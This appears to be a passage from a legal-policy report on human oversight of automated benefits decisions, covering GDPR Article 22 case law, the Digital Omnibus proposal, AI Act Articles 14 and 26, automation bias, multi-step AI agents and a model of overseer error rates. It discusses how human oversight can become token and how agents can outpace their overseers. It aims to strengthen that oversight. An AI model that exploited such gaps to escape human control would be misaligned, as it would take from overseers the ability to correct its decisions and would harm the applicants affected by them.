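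Huq would give people a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead of a human one. In statistics, a system is well calibrated if, for example, the outcomes it rates 80% likely happen about 80% of the time. Huq uses the term more broadly to cover due process, privacy and equality as well. The advantage of this right is that correcting the system helps everyone, including people who would never have complained.

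A right to good calibration may not help someone like Catherine Taylor. Huq is mainly concerned with whether the system that classified her was flawed, and an error in her case does not by itself establish a wrong. Criminal courts also accept that they will sometimes convict an innocent person, but they allow appeals. A family that cannot pay its rent needs a new decision more than an assurance that the system is usually right. A legislator could grant both a right to good calibration and a right to have errors in one's own case corrected, since the two are compatible.

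### A system more accurate than every official

Suppose the benefits office buys a system that judges eligibility more accurately than any of its officials, for every group of applicants. The officials might still improve the results if they mainly overrode wrong refusals, so suppose also that their checks do more harm than good. The argument that officials should stay in charge to correct errors then fails, and anyone who relied on it alone would have to tell them to stop intervening.

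Individual justice remains a reason for human decisions where the law leaves a question open, because accuracy can only be measured against a correct answer. An income limit provides a correct answer, but for "hardship" testers could only compare the system's decisions with judgments people had made in other cases, which is little help to an applicant whose situation is new. The applicant also needs a law that permits exceptions. The Dutch childcare law had no hardship clause, so a perfectly accurate system applying the courts' harsh interpretation would have demanded the same ruinous repayments, and a sympathetic official would have had little legal room to refuse.

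The argument from reciprocity also holds when a system is more accurate than officials, since none of its premises depends on accuracy, but following it then leads to more errors. If officials would wrongly refuse 100 benefit applicants a month and the system only 40, keeping the officials in charge means that 60 more eligible applicants go without their benefit. Accepting those extra errors is easier to defend for a criminal conviction, in which a community condemns one of its members, than for a routine income check.

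Accountability depends on whether the system gives reasons for its decisions. The head of an office that automates its decisions can defend the system by showing that it makes fewer mistakes than officials did, but that doesn't tell a refused applicant which condition she failed. Nobody can properly answer for her case if the system produces only a verdict. If it also shows the income figure it used, she can dispute the figure, and the head can answer for the refusal without having made the decision.

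### The dispute of November 2026

AI companies have begun to argue about whether humanity should hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI. On 25 November 2026, Axios reported in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* that some Anthropic employees think this will happen, and in many cases should. It also cited past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued for keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic. Anthropic said it trains its model, Claude, not to undermine human oversight.

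In Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026), Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will, though Axios stood by its report. He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and distinguished AI governing society from AI completing a task, such as driving a car.

Amodei's distinction is useful, but benefits decisions fall on both sides of it. Checking one applicant's income against a limit is a task, while deciding what counts as hardship for thousands of families is governing them, even if the software does it one file at a time.

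### What each argument requires of the human role

| Argument | Who is needed | What they must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Error correction | Someone with information that the system lacks | Find errors without adding worse ones; a sample of files may be enough |
| Individual justice | An official who hears the applicant | Depart from the proposal for an unforeseen reason, where the law allows it |
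| Reciprocity | People who could face the same decision | Make the decision themselves |
| Accountability | A named manager | Justify refusals, change or stop the system, and face consequences |

The four officials at the benefits office fit none of these roles well. They see a proposed answer before they have formed a view, have little time to speak to applicants, and cannot change the software. Hiring more officials would give them more time but no new powers. The office needs an accountable manager in any case, and officials who hear applicants wherever the law leaves room for judgment. Testing can show whether routine checks of the remaining files are worth the delay. A panel of citizens would be slow and expensive, so it makes most sense for the most serious decisions, such as whether to demand a repayment that would ruin a family.

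## When a decision counts as automated

An official at the benefits office confirms every refusal before the letter goes out, but the law may still treat the refusal as automated under Article 22 GDPR, which restricts important decisions that computers make alone. If Article 22 applies, the office needs specific legal permission for its system. Otherwise, it only has to follow the GDPR's general rules. Adding an official can therefore improve the office's legal position even if the official never changes an outcome.

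### Three conditions and three exceptions

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), first interpreted Article 22 in December 2023. The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the credit agency involved, sets out three conditions, all of which must hold:

1. There is a decision.
2. It is based solely on automated processing, which includes profiling (using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone).
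3. It has legal effects for the person, or affects them in a similarly significant way.

An *Article 22 decision* is one that meets all three conditions. Refusing a benefit clearly has legal effects, because it settles whether the state owes the applicant money. A rejected job applicant usually had no legal claim to an interview, but losing the chance can matter just as much. The GDPR's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example of a decision with such effects. The GDPR doesn't define "decision", and organisations remain unsure which cases count. Respondents to a Dutch consultation asked what the word means and when a decision affects someone significantly, according to *Samenvatting Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025).

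Article 22(2) allows such decisions in three cases: when they are necessary for a contract with the person, when EU or national law authorises them and provides safeguards, or when the person has explicitly consented. A bank might rely on the contract exception for an online loan. The benefits office can't, because it has no contract with its applicants. It can't rely much on consent either, because a family that needs the money for rent is hardly free to refuse.

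That leaves authorisation by statute. The CJEU held that the statute must itself contain safeguards, including sound statistical methods, measures against errors and discrimination, and at least a right to human intervention and to challenge the decision. The processing must also respect the GDPR's general principles. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin. An office that automates disability benefits would need explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest before basing decisions on medical records.

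### A prohibition or a right to invoke

Lawyers long disagreed about what kind of rule Article 22 is. It appears in the GDPR's chapter on individual rights, and its opening words, "the data subject shall have the right", suggest a right that a person must claim. On that reading, if the benefits office refused 2,000 applications a month by computer and 50 applicants objected, the other 1,950 refusals would be lawful, including those of applicants who had never heard of Article 22.

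The exceptions fit this reading badly. Someone who has explicitly consented to an automated decision is not objecting to it, so a right to object would hardly need a consent exception. And people can demand human intervention even when the contract or consent exception applies, so if the main rule gave them only that right, these exceptions would change almost nothing.

The CJEU settled the matter in SCHUFA when it called Article 22(1) a "prohibition in principle" and held that individuals do not have to invoke it. All 2,000 refusals would therefore be unlawful unless an exception applied. The Dutch state secretaries Van Marum and Struycken (2025) also told parliament that the provision prohibits such decisions.

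### SCHUFA and the score that was a decision

SCHUFA is a private German company that sells credit information. It assigns a person to a group with similar characteristics and uses that group's past behaviour to predict whether the person will repay. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held on her and to erase some of it. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined the method, but cited trade secrecy and would not reveal which factors it used or how it weighted them. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

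The data protection authority of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint in 2020. She went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether calculating the score was itself an Article 22 decision.

The CJEU held that a credit score is itself an automated decision where the lender "draws strongly" on it. The court read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. Software alone produced the score, which met the second condition. For the third, the court relied on the Wiesbaden judges' finding that an insufficient score led the bank to refuse the loan in almost all cases, which meant the score played a "determining role".

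The CJEU also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic of its score. The bank would have to, but it generally wouldn't know the logic, so each company could send the applicant to the other.

The ruling makes Article 22 harder to avoid, because even decision support can be an Article 22 decision if the recipient nearly always follows it. A bank employee who signs the refusal does not change how SCHUFA produced the score. But the court set no threshold for how heavily a lender must rely on the scores. A lender that rejects 98 of 100 people with low scores draws strongly on the scores, whereas one that rejects 60 may or may not. As Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the result rests on a factual finding about what the bank did with the scores, so a court may reach a different result for a lender that uses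 them differently.

How far SCHUFA applies when one organisation both runs the system and decides is less clear. The argument about a gap in protection depended on the agency, the bank and the customer being separate parties, whereas the benefits office runs its own system and can be made to explain it. Still, the reasoning about the determining role doesn't depend on who runs the system, and it would be odd if an office could avoid the rule by producing the score itself. The Dutch government read the case broadly in a document published by the Senate (Eerste Kamer, 2025). It took Article 22 to apply if the outcome depends mainly on an automatically generated probability, even if a human takes the final decision.

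In February 2025, the CJEU ruled on credit scoring again in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, after a mobile phone company refused an Austrian woman a contract. The ruling mainly concerned what explanation she could demand, and it left the SCHUFA test in place.

### When human involvement counts

*CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, by the London barristers' chambers Cloisters, notes that the word "solely" has long been a concern. Read literally, it would let an organisation escape the prohibition by paying someone to click "approve". In 2019 the researcher Ben Wagner called this practice *quasi-automation*, in which a person serves as a rubber stamp in an otherwise fully automated process.

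An official who merely confirms automated decisions can leave applicants worse off than full automation would. A benefits office that openly automates its decisions needs a statute with safeguards. If it adds an official who confirms every decision, and a court accepts this as human involvement, applicants get the same refusals without those safeguards.

The EU's data protection authorities said in guidelines revised in 2018 that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by inventing human involvement. Under the guidelines, the person involved must have the authority and competence to change the decision, consider all the relevant data, and do more than make a token gesture. The guidelines do not bind courts, but courts have asked similar questions.

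On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in cases that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had closed several drivers' accounts after its software found signs of fraud. According to Uber, a specialist team investigated such cases, and two members had to agree before an account was closed. The district court had accepted this explanation in 2021, but the appeal judges wanted evidence of what the employees actually did. Uber had not shown what qualifications or knowledge they had, and nobody had spoken to the drivers before closing their accounts. The court concluded that the human involvement was little more than symbolic and that Article 22 applied.

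The Ola case was mainly about access to information. The drivers wanted to know how the company's software assessed them, and the court ordered Ola to explain automated decisions that used inputs such as fraud scores and profiles of drivers' earnings.

The Uber ruling is particularly useful for its approach to evidence. Requiring two employees to agree is, on paper, a stronger safeguard than review by one official, but it still makes sense to expect the company to prove that they did more than approve the software's findings, because it knows how its staff work and the driver doesn't. The benefits office should expect to have to prove the same about its officials. It might do so with a log of what each official opened and changed, but not with a job description that says "reviews refusals".

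The Dutch data protection authority has gone into more detail, partly because Dutch public bodies use so many systems that select people for checks. In advice dated 10 October 2024, the authority said that these bodies may automatically select people by risk without a specific law, provided that meaningful human intervention follows (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2024). They must first examine and address the risk of discrimination, then reassess it periodically. A government letter published by the Eerste Kamer adds that any consequences for the person may begin only after the human intervention.

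In July 2025 the authority followed this with practical guidance on making human intervention meaningful, announced in *Better decision-making with AI* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025). According to *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025), on the government website Digital Government, the intervention should help organisations decide thoughtfully and avoid unintentionally excluding or discriminating against people. Several respondents to the consultation had asked about the guidance's legal status. It is soft law, but an organisation that ignores it will find it harder to persuade the same authority that its officials did their job properly.

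### Five versions of the benefits office

Concrete cases make the conditions easier to judge. Some of the answers below are predictions, because no court has ruled on these exact facts.

#### The official confirms every refusal in seconds

At ten seconds per file, one official could confirm the month's 2,000 refusals in less than six hours. Nobody can read an application and its evidence in ten seconds, so the refusals are almost certainly Article 22 decisions, and the office needs a statute that authorises them.

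The time matters more here than the rate of agreement. Suppose 40 of the 2,000 proposals are wrong. A perfect official would confirm the other 1,960, or 98%, and a careless one would confirm 100%. A court that looked only at the rate of agreement could hardly tell them apart. The SCHUFA test has the same weakness, since people also "draw strongly" on a system when they have checked it carefully and found it right. It is better to ask whether the official would have noticed a wrong proposal, which tests with known errors can show.

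#### The system only ranks files

Suppose the system just puts the files most likely to contain errors at the top of the list, without proposing any refusals, and officials then investigate and decide. Under the Dutch authority's approach, the office doesn't need a specific law for this if it has dealt with the risk of discrimination and nothing happens to the applicant before an official has properly intervened.

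That last condition is easy to break. The Dutch risk score could delay a family's payment before an official had looked at the file, and a month without money can significantly affect a poor household. In 2020 the authority still considered Article 22 inapplicable to that model, but its later advice, written after SCHUFA, gives more reason to ask what happens to the family while it waits.

Ranking also matters more when resources run out. If a hardship fund has money for 300 families and officials work down a list of 500, the order of the list may determine who gets nothing.

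#### The system grants but never refuses

Here the software approves the straightforward applications and sends all the others to an official. Article 22 does not mention harm, and an approval has legal effects, so on a literal reading each automatic approval is an Article 22 decision and the office needs a statute. One can argue that the rule exists to protect people from the risks of automation and should not cover decisions that give applicants what they asked for. The preamble's example is a refusal of credit, which gives this argument some support.

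The literal reading is safer because a grant can also do damage, as it did to Dutch parents who had to repay automatic awards. An applicant who gets 200 euros a month when she is entitled to 300 has been partly refused. Officials will also know that the system did not approve the files that reach them. If they start treating this as a warning sign, the system is influencing refusals.

#### The official decides first and sees the score afterwards

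The official reads the file and records a decision before seeing the system's answer, which serves as a second opinion. Of the five arrangements, this is the best for staying outside Article 22.

Having an official decide before seeing the system's score works only if the official feels free to disagree with the system. Suppose the system would refuse 2,000 applicants and the official's first decision is to approve 200 of them. After seeing the scores, the official changes 190 of these approvals to refusals. The office can truthfully say that a human decided first in every case, but the software probably determined the outcome for those 190 people. This could happen if the office required a written justification only for disagreeing with the system. A log of both the first and final decisions would reveal the pattern.

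#### A language model drafts the reasons

If an official has already decided to refuse an application and a language model only turns the official's notes into a letter, a human has made the decision and Article 22 probably does not apply. The official must still check the letter, because a model can produce a plausible reason that played no part in the decision. The applicant would then argue against the wrong point in her appeal.

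If the model drafts a refusal before the official has opened the file, the draft acts as a recommendation, and a well-written one may be more persuasive than a bare score. An official who signs such drafts without reading the evidence is in the same position as the one who confirms refusals in seconds.

### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

The Commission wants to change the rule. On 19 November 2025 it proposed a package of amendments to EU digital law, described in the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. The postponement of the AI Act's high-risk rules is already law, but the GDPR amendments are still under negotiation.

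The Commission's text would drop the phrase "right not to be subject to" and allow a decision with legal or similarly significant effects to be based solely on automated processing "only where" one of the three exceptions applied. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) objects that this moves away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian employees' interests in Brussels, writes that the Commission wants to abandon the general ban.

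This criticism seems overstated for the first sentence. "Allowed only where" and "prohibited unless" are logically equivalent, and the new wording would remove the old argument that people have to invoke the rule themselves. But it also presents automation as normal, subject to conditions, which could influence how courts interpret doubtful cases.

The change to the contract exception would matter more in practice. Suppose a bank employee could assess a small loan in half an hour. On a strict reading, the bank cannot call an automated decision "necessary" for the contract, because a human could have made it. Under the Commission's text, it would no longer matter whether a human could have decided. Banks, insurers and online employers could use the exception much more freely, although applicants would keep the right to ask for human intervention afterwards. The change would not help the benefits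 office, which would still need a statute.

National governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, were more cautious. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), their first compromise appeared to remove the changes to the structure of Article 22. A later draft of 22 June, the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), restores the "right not to be subject to" wording. However, its preamble keeps the Commission's point that, for contracts, the possibility of a human taking the decision does not prevent the company from automating it. The June draft would therefore preserve the form of the present rule but widen its most commercially useful exception.

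The governments agreed their final position on 21 October 2026, so details of the June wording may have changed. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. Public debate has concentrated on other parts of the package. In a joint opinion of February 2026, the EU's data protection authorities opposed a narrower definition of personal data, and the governments kept the existing one, according to White in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The definition also affects automated decisions, because Article 22 protects only people whose personal data an organisation processes.

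The EU institutions cannot start negotiating until the European Parliament adopts its position, which it expects to do in February 2027 (Cornelißen 2026, *Daten-Omnibus*). That is too late for the EU's heads of government, who had asked for agreement by the end of 2026. Until a new text takes effect, the benefits office has to apply Article 22 as originally worded and as the CJEU interpreted it in SCHUFA.

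## What the AI Act requires of human oversight

Having an official confirm every refusal may take the benefits office outside Article 22 GDPR, but it does not take the office outside the AI Act. The Act assumes that people will work with high-risk systems and regulates how they supervise them, mainly through Article 14, which binds the provider, and Article 26, which binds the deployer. Both articles use the phrase "human oversight", which in everyday use can mean several different jobs.

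### Four roles

These jobs differ in what happens if the person does nothing, and *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) bases its definitions on this kind of test. A person is *in the loop* if the system cannot produce a decision without them, which makes their involvement *constitutive*. A person is *on the loop* if the system produces decisions by default but the person can prevent, change or override them, which makes their involvement *corrective*.

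Someone *in command* decides whether the organisation uses the system, and for what. Someone who carries out a *human review* re-examines a single decision after it has been made.

| Role | At the benefits office | If this person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Official who must confirm each refusal | No refusal goes out |
| On the loop | Team leader who watches the proposals and can hold letters back | Refusals go out unchecked |
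| In command | Head of the office, who decides which benefits the system handles | The system carries on as before |
| Review | Official who re-examines a refusal when the applicant objects | The refusal stands |

A small change in procedure can move a person from one role to another. If the office sends each letter automatically unless an official objects within two days, the official is on the loop, because the letter goes out even if no one reviews it. A well-known scale of automation from 2000 puts approval and a time-limited veto on neighbouring levels, suggesting that a veto gives the machine only slightly more authority. Baum and Laux regard this as a difference in kind. They also use "in the loop" more strictly than the 2019 ethics guidelines, which applied it to a person who could intervene throughout. Under Baum and Laux's usage, someone who can intervene but need not is on the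 loop.

The timing of oversight also affects which decisions it can change. A team leader who holds back a doubtful letter changes that decision, while one who reads the logs every Friday can only change later ones, for example by asking the provider to adjust the system. People can also set limits before the system acts and revise them based on the results, which Baum and Laux call anticipatory oversight. For instance, the office might rule that the system may never propose stopping payments to a family with children.

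### Monitoring compared with a signature

Baum and Laux argue that good monitoring may protect people better than a perfunctory signature. In their view, the wording of Article 22 GDPR makes the test whether a human was present in the decision, while Article 14 of the AI Act requires the human to be effective. They define an overseer as someone prepared and able to monitor the system and intervene to reduce its risks substantially. By that definition, an official who clicks "approve" 2,000 times a month may not be overseeing the system, even though every refusal requires their approval.

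Suppose again that 40 of the 2,000 proposed refusals are wrong. If the four officials sign everything quickly, they might catch two. If they instead let most letters go out and spend three hours on each of the 200 files with the most doubtful data, they might catch 15. That protects more applicants, provided the office knows which files are doubtful.

But the 1,800 refusals that nobody opens are probably Article 22 decisions, so the arrangement is unlawful without a statute that provides safeguards, even though it protects applicants better.

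The argument also depends partly on Baum and Laux's definition of the overseer's role as outside the chain that produces the decision. They do not offer this definition as an interpretation of the Act's terms. Article 14 expressly covers systems that make recommendations "for decisions to be taken by natural persons", so the official who decides can also be the overseer.

Baum and Laux accept that one person may hold both roles, but they warn that someone who keeps a process running easily loses the distance needed to criticise it. In their example, an early-warning system gradually reshapes an intensive-care doctor's sense of danger, until the doctor judges risk in the system's terms even when overriding it. An official who has handled proposed refusals for two years may likewise look only for the problems that the system usually flags. Baum and Laux suggest adding an independent person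 at a higher level to study patterns across many decisions, and designing software that shows where an official's judgment differs from an independent benchmark.

### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

Most of the AI Act's high-risk requirements concern procedure and paperwork. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, 2026) breaks Articles 9 to 15 into 87 requirements and finds that only 27 directly address risks specific to AI. The share is higher in Article 14, on human oversight, where eight of the twelve requirements directly address such risks. The four people who classified the requirements were all AI specialists from one institution, and they agreed least about which ones address AI-specific risks, so lawyers might count differently.

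Paragraph 1 requires providers to design high-risk systems, including their screens and controls, so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. A good appeals procedure therefore cannot make up for a system that nobody can supervise in operation.

Under **paragraph 2**, the purpose of human oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, from foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. A company that sells its system to an office handling 100 proposed refusals a day can arguably foresee that officials will confirm some of them without reading the file.

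**Paragraph 3** requires oversight measures to match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. In the example, the software company would design the screen and the office would limit the caseload.

**Paragraph 4** lists five things that the system must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The Act does not specify how, so the examples below are only one way for the benefits office and its supplier to comply.

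| Overseers must be able to | The software company could build | The office could add |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Understand the system's capacities and limits, and notice malfunctions | Error rates for different groups, and an alert when refusals suddenly rise | Someone who follows up the alerts |
| (b) Remain aware of automation bias | A screen that shows the evidence first | Training with examples of wrong proposals |
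| (c) Interpret the output correctly | The income figure and the rule behind each proposal | Officials who know the benefit rules |
| (d) Disregard, override or reverse an output | An override that takes no longer than a confirmation | A promise not to penalise justified overrides |
| (e) Intervene in the system or stop it | A stop function that passes open files to officials | A named person who may use it, and a plan for working by hand |

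The stop function must bring the system to a halt "in a safe state". A factory robot is usually safe when it stands still, but halting a benefits system completely could leave families without money. A safe stop for that system would keep existing payments going while officials take over new applications.

**Paragraph 5** adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that matches faces in a station with a list of wanted people. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Separate verification matters because, if each person wrongly accepts one false match in five, both will accept only one in 25 when they judge independently, but one in five when the second simply follows the first.

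The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match in these areas can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry. The rule does not cover benefits decisions, so one official is enough there.

### What Article 26 adds

Under Article 26, the benefits office must follow the provider's instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system and retain the automatic logs it controls, generally for at least six months. If it has reason to think that the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authority.

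An official who can confirm a refusal alone but needs a manager's approval to override one has little practical authority to override, even if the software offers that option. Article 26 sets no maximum caseload, but an office that gives officials no time to read the evidence can hardly claim to support them.

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that there is a gap between the two articles, because providers must specify oversight measures but nothing clearly obliges deployers to implement them. Article 26 requires deployers to assign competent overseers, monitor the system passively and suspend its use if a risk appears.

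This reading is probably too pessimistic. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to describe the oversight measures, and Article 26 requires deployers to follow the instructions. If the software company writes that an official should handle no more than ten proposed refusals a day, the office breaches Article 26 by assigning an official 25 a day. But the office's duty is only as precise as the instructions, and a company that wants to sell to understaffed offices has a reason to write "allow adequate time for review" instead.

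### Adding a person does not lower the risk category

Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, a company cannot avoid these duties by presenting its system as a mere aid to officials. Whether a system falls under a use listed in Annex III depends on its intended purpose, which does not change when a person confirms the output. The duty of human oversight follows from high-risk status, so providing that oversight does not remove the status.

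A provider can still claim an exemption under Article 6(3) if its system does one of four limited things:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
- It detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it.
- It prepares for an assessment.

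Providers judge for themselves whether their systems qualify, but the Commission wants them to interpret the conditions narrowly. A system that profiles people never qualifies. Human involvement matters only as evidence that the system's task is limited in one of these ways.

The draft's examples closely match the work of the benefits office. A system that recommends whether to grant unemployment benefit is high-risk even though a case handler decides. A system that flags applications for an official to check for fraud, as the Dutch risk model did, is also high-risk because a flag can delay or suspend a payment. Systems that rank applications when resources are short and systems that only grant benefits are high-risk too.

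Small differences in a chatbot's task can change whether it counts as high-risk. A chatbot that gives the case handler an applicant's age can be exempt, while one that answers legal questions about that applicant's eligibility is high-risk. By the same reasoning, a language model that polishes a refusal letter after an official has decided would probably be exempt, but one that drafts the refusal before the official decides would not.

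Under the draft, an improvement to completed work must not change the applicant's rights or legal position. If an official decides before seeing the system's score, the company might argue that the score merely improves completed work. But the system does more than that if officials turn approvals into refusals after seeing the score.

One example in the European Commission's draft is hard to reconcile with the general rule. The draft would exempt a system that summarises medical reports for decisions on healthcare benefits, because the case handler must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. But people use summaries to avoid reading the full text. If a summary omits a diagnosis and the case handler reads nothing else, the omission can determine the outcome, and the provider will have avoided Article 14 by relying on a review that nobody carried out.

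The draft may still change. The consultation ran until 23 July 2026, and in September the European Commission's information page, *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, still described the text as awaiting formal adoption. Even the final version will not be binding, although authorities will probably treat it as a benchmark, according to the law firm Jones Day's summary, *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026). The Commission will issue further guidelines to help companies comply, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026).

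### The missing standard on oversight

Article 14 sets goals and leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards. These standards are voluntary, but a system that follows them is presumed to comply with the law. A provider that chooses another method must show that the method works.

In May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write the standards. For human oversight, the standards were to cover both kinds of measure in Article 14(3), those that providers build in and those that they leave to deployers. The measures should let people understand, monitor, interpret, assess and influence how a system operates. The request also covers the two-person check for biometric identification. The bodies planned to cover oversight, logging and transparency in one document.

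The harmonised standards were not ready by the original deadline of April 2025 or the extended one of August 2025. The European Parliamentary Research Service reports that the first appeared only in October 2026 and that the rest were still in development. The published standard covers quality management for providers of AI systems. It can help the software company organise its design work, but it cannot replace a standard on what officials must be able to see and do.

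Gardhouse and colleagues note that most members of the committee responsible for the missing standard come from industry, while universities and civil society groups often lack the resources to take part. Deciding how many wrong refusals an overseer may miss is partly a value judgment, and claimants have at least as much at stake in it as software companies. If the standards process fails, the Commission can issue binding "common specifications".

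### What "effective" leaves open

The AI Act does not define "effectively overseen". An official who catches 30 of 40 wrong refusals is more effective than one who catches two, but the Act gives no standard for deciding whether 30 is enough. Baum and Laux face the same difficulty with their own definition, which requires a "substantial" reduction of risk. They acknowledge that there is no agreed measure of "safe enough".

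Without a threshold, assessors may only check whether oversight exists. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) translates the Act's requirements into practical checks and divides them into controls, which examine procedures and safeguards, and tests, which measure how a system behaves. It proposes several tests for technical robustness, including deliberate attacks and extreme workloads, but all seven of its checks for human agency and oversight are controls, such as confirming that an operator can take over and that logs exist. The benefits office could pass those two checks even if its officials had never caught an error.

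A defender of the Act can reply that no single number would suit face recognition, exam grading and benefits alike. Paragraph 2 also gives "effective" some content, because oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks, and a supervisor can ask for evidence that it does. This is a good reason to keep a general term in the statute, but until the standard on oversight appears, each provider largely sets its own threshold.

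### Awareness of automation bias

Article 14(4)(b) requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for evidence against it. Laux and Ruschemeier believe this is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias explicitly (*Automation Bias in the AI Act*, 2025). They object that awareness is a weak goal. A company could satisfy the literal wording with a yellow banner warning officials not to trust the system too much, even if the officials went on confirming every output.

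The software company that bears this duty also controls only some of the causes of automation bias. Psychological research links the bias to the design of the system, but also to individual, motivational and organisational factors. A company that improves the screen still cannot stop a manager from praising the official who closes the most files.

Enforcement is also difficult, because an authority can prove that an official relied too much on the system only if it knows what an unbiased official would have decided. For an open term such as "hardship", there may be no agreed answer.

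The rest of Article 14 partly answers the objection. A provider must satisfy every paragraph, so a banner that meets point (b) does not excuse a design that prevents the effective oversight required by paragraph 1. The office must also give its overseers training and support under Article 26. Together, these duties come close to a duty to reduce the bias, but a court would have to infer it. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the harmonised standards should refer to the latest research on automation bias. The requirements could then develop with the evidence, but small suppliers would have to follow a complex scientific literature.

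### Agents that act over many steps

An AI agent pursues a goal through a series of actions with limited human supervision. At the benefits office, an agent might write to an applicant's employer, compare the reply with bank data, request a missing document, close the file when the deadline passes and draft the refusal. An official who sees only the draft may never discover that the agent wrote to the wrong employer.

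Gardhouse and colleagues argue that Article 14(4) assumes a kind of control that is hard to achieve with agents. Overseers would have to follow an agent's behaviour in real time, yet agents can work faster than people can read and may pass tasks to one another. An automatic stop works only if someone has foreseen what should trigger it. Reversing an action requires an earlier safe state to return to, and if a family loses its home after the office stops a benefit, restoring the benefit does not return the home.

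Harm can also build up from steps that each look minor. Gardhouse and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude ran an office vending machine and lost money over a month, partly by selling metal cubes below cost and giving steep discounts to employees who asked. Newer models with better oversight tools did much better at Anthropic's offices, but the same system lost over $1,000 at the Wall Street Journal and gave away a games console.

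The law already addresses part of this objection. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, linked agents that together serve a high-risk purpose count as one system, so a company cannot escape the rules by splitting a decision to refuse someone into tasks that look harmless. Article 14 also has no exception for systems that are difficult to supervise. If nobody can effectively oversee an agent that decides on benefits, its provider may not put it on the market for that use. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that close supervision can remove much of the commercial reason for using agents. This is a real drawback, but relaxing supervision for that reason would leave the most autonomous systems with the weakest oversight.

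Limits set in advance are the most promising way to reconcile the two. Baum and Laux expect them to remain workable where agents act too fast for anyone to react. The office could let the agent collect documents freely but require an official's approval before it closes a file, stops a payment or refuses an application. Benefits decisions usually take days, so a pause of a few hours matters little. However, such limits cover only the dangers someone foresaw, so the office also needs a log that lets officials retrace the agent's earlier steps.

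If the agent needed approval at too many steps, officials would go back to signing with little review. At five approvals per file, 2,000 files a month would produce 10,000 requests, and each of the four officials would have less than four minutes per request. The office should therefore require approval only for steps that can harm an applicant.

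## How well human overseers catch errors

The AI Act sets no threshold for effective oversight, but a simple model shows what an authority would have to measure to judge it. Researchers have measured some of these quantities among doctors, recruiters and bank staff, but public offices have usually recorded only how often their officials disagree with the system.

### When checks reduce errors

Suppose a share *e* of a system's outputs is wrong. Overseers catch and correct a share *d* of the wrong outputs, but they also spoil a share *f* of the right ones by overriding them. The errors left at the end are the ones they missed plus the ones they added:

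final error rate = *e*(1 − *d*) + *f*(1 − *e*)

Oversight lowers the total number of errors only if *e* is greater than *f*/(*f* + *d*).

If the officials at the benefits office catch 30% of the wrong refusals and overturn 5% of the correct ones, the threshold is 0.05/0.35, or about 14%. The table applies these rates to the month's 2,000 proposed refusals.

| Wrong proposals | Caught | Correct refusals overturned | Wrongful refusals left | Total errors after checks |
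|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 120 | 80 | 280 | 360 |
| 286 | 86 | 86 | 200 | 286 |
| 100 | 30 | 95 | 70 | 165 |

When 400 proposals are wrong, the checks cut the number of errors to 360. When only 100 are wrong, the checks raise it to 165, although the officials work exactly as well as before. A software update that makes the system more accurate can therefore make the checks harmful.

That conclusion depends on counting all errors as equally bad. In the last row, the checks still reduce wrongful refusals from 100 to 70, but they also cause 95 payments to people who are not entitled to them. If the benefit is 900 euros a month, the office pays out 85,500 euros a month by mistake, or 2,850 euros for each of the 30 families spared a wrongful refusal. The checks are worth having if a wrongful refusal is more than about three times as bad as a wrongful payment.

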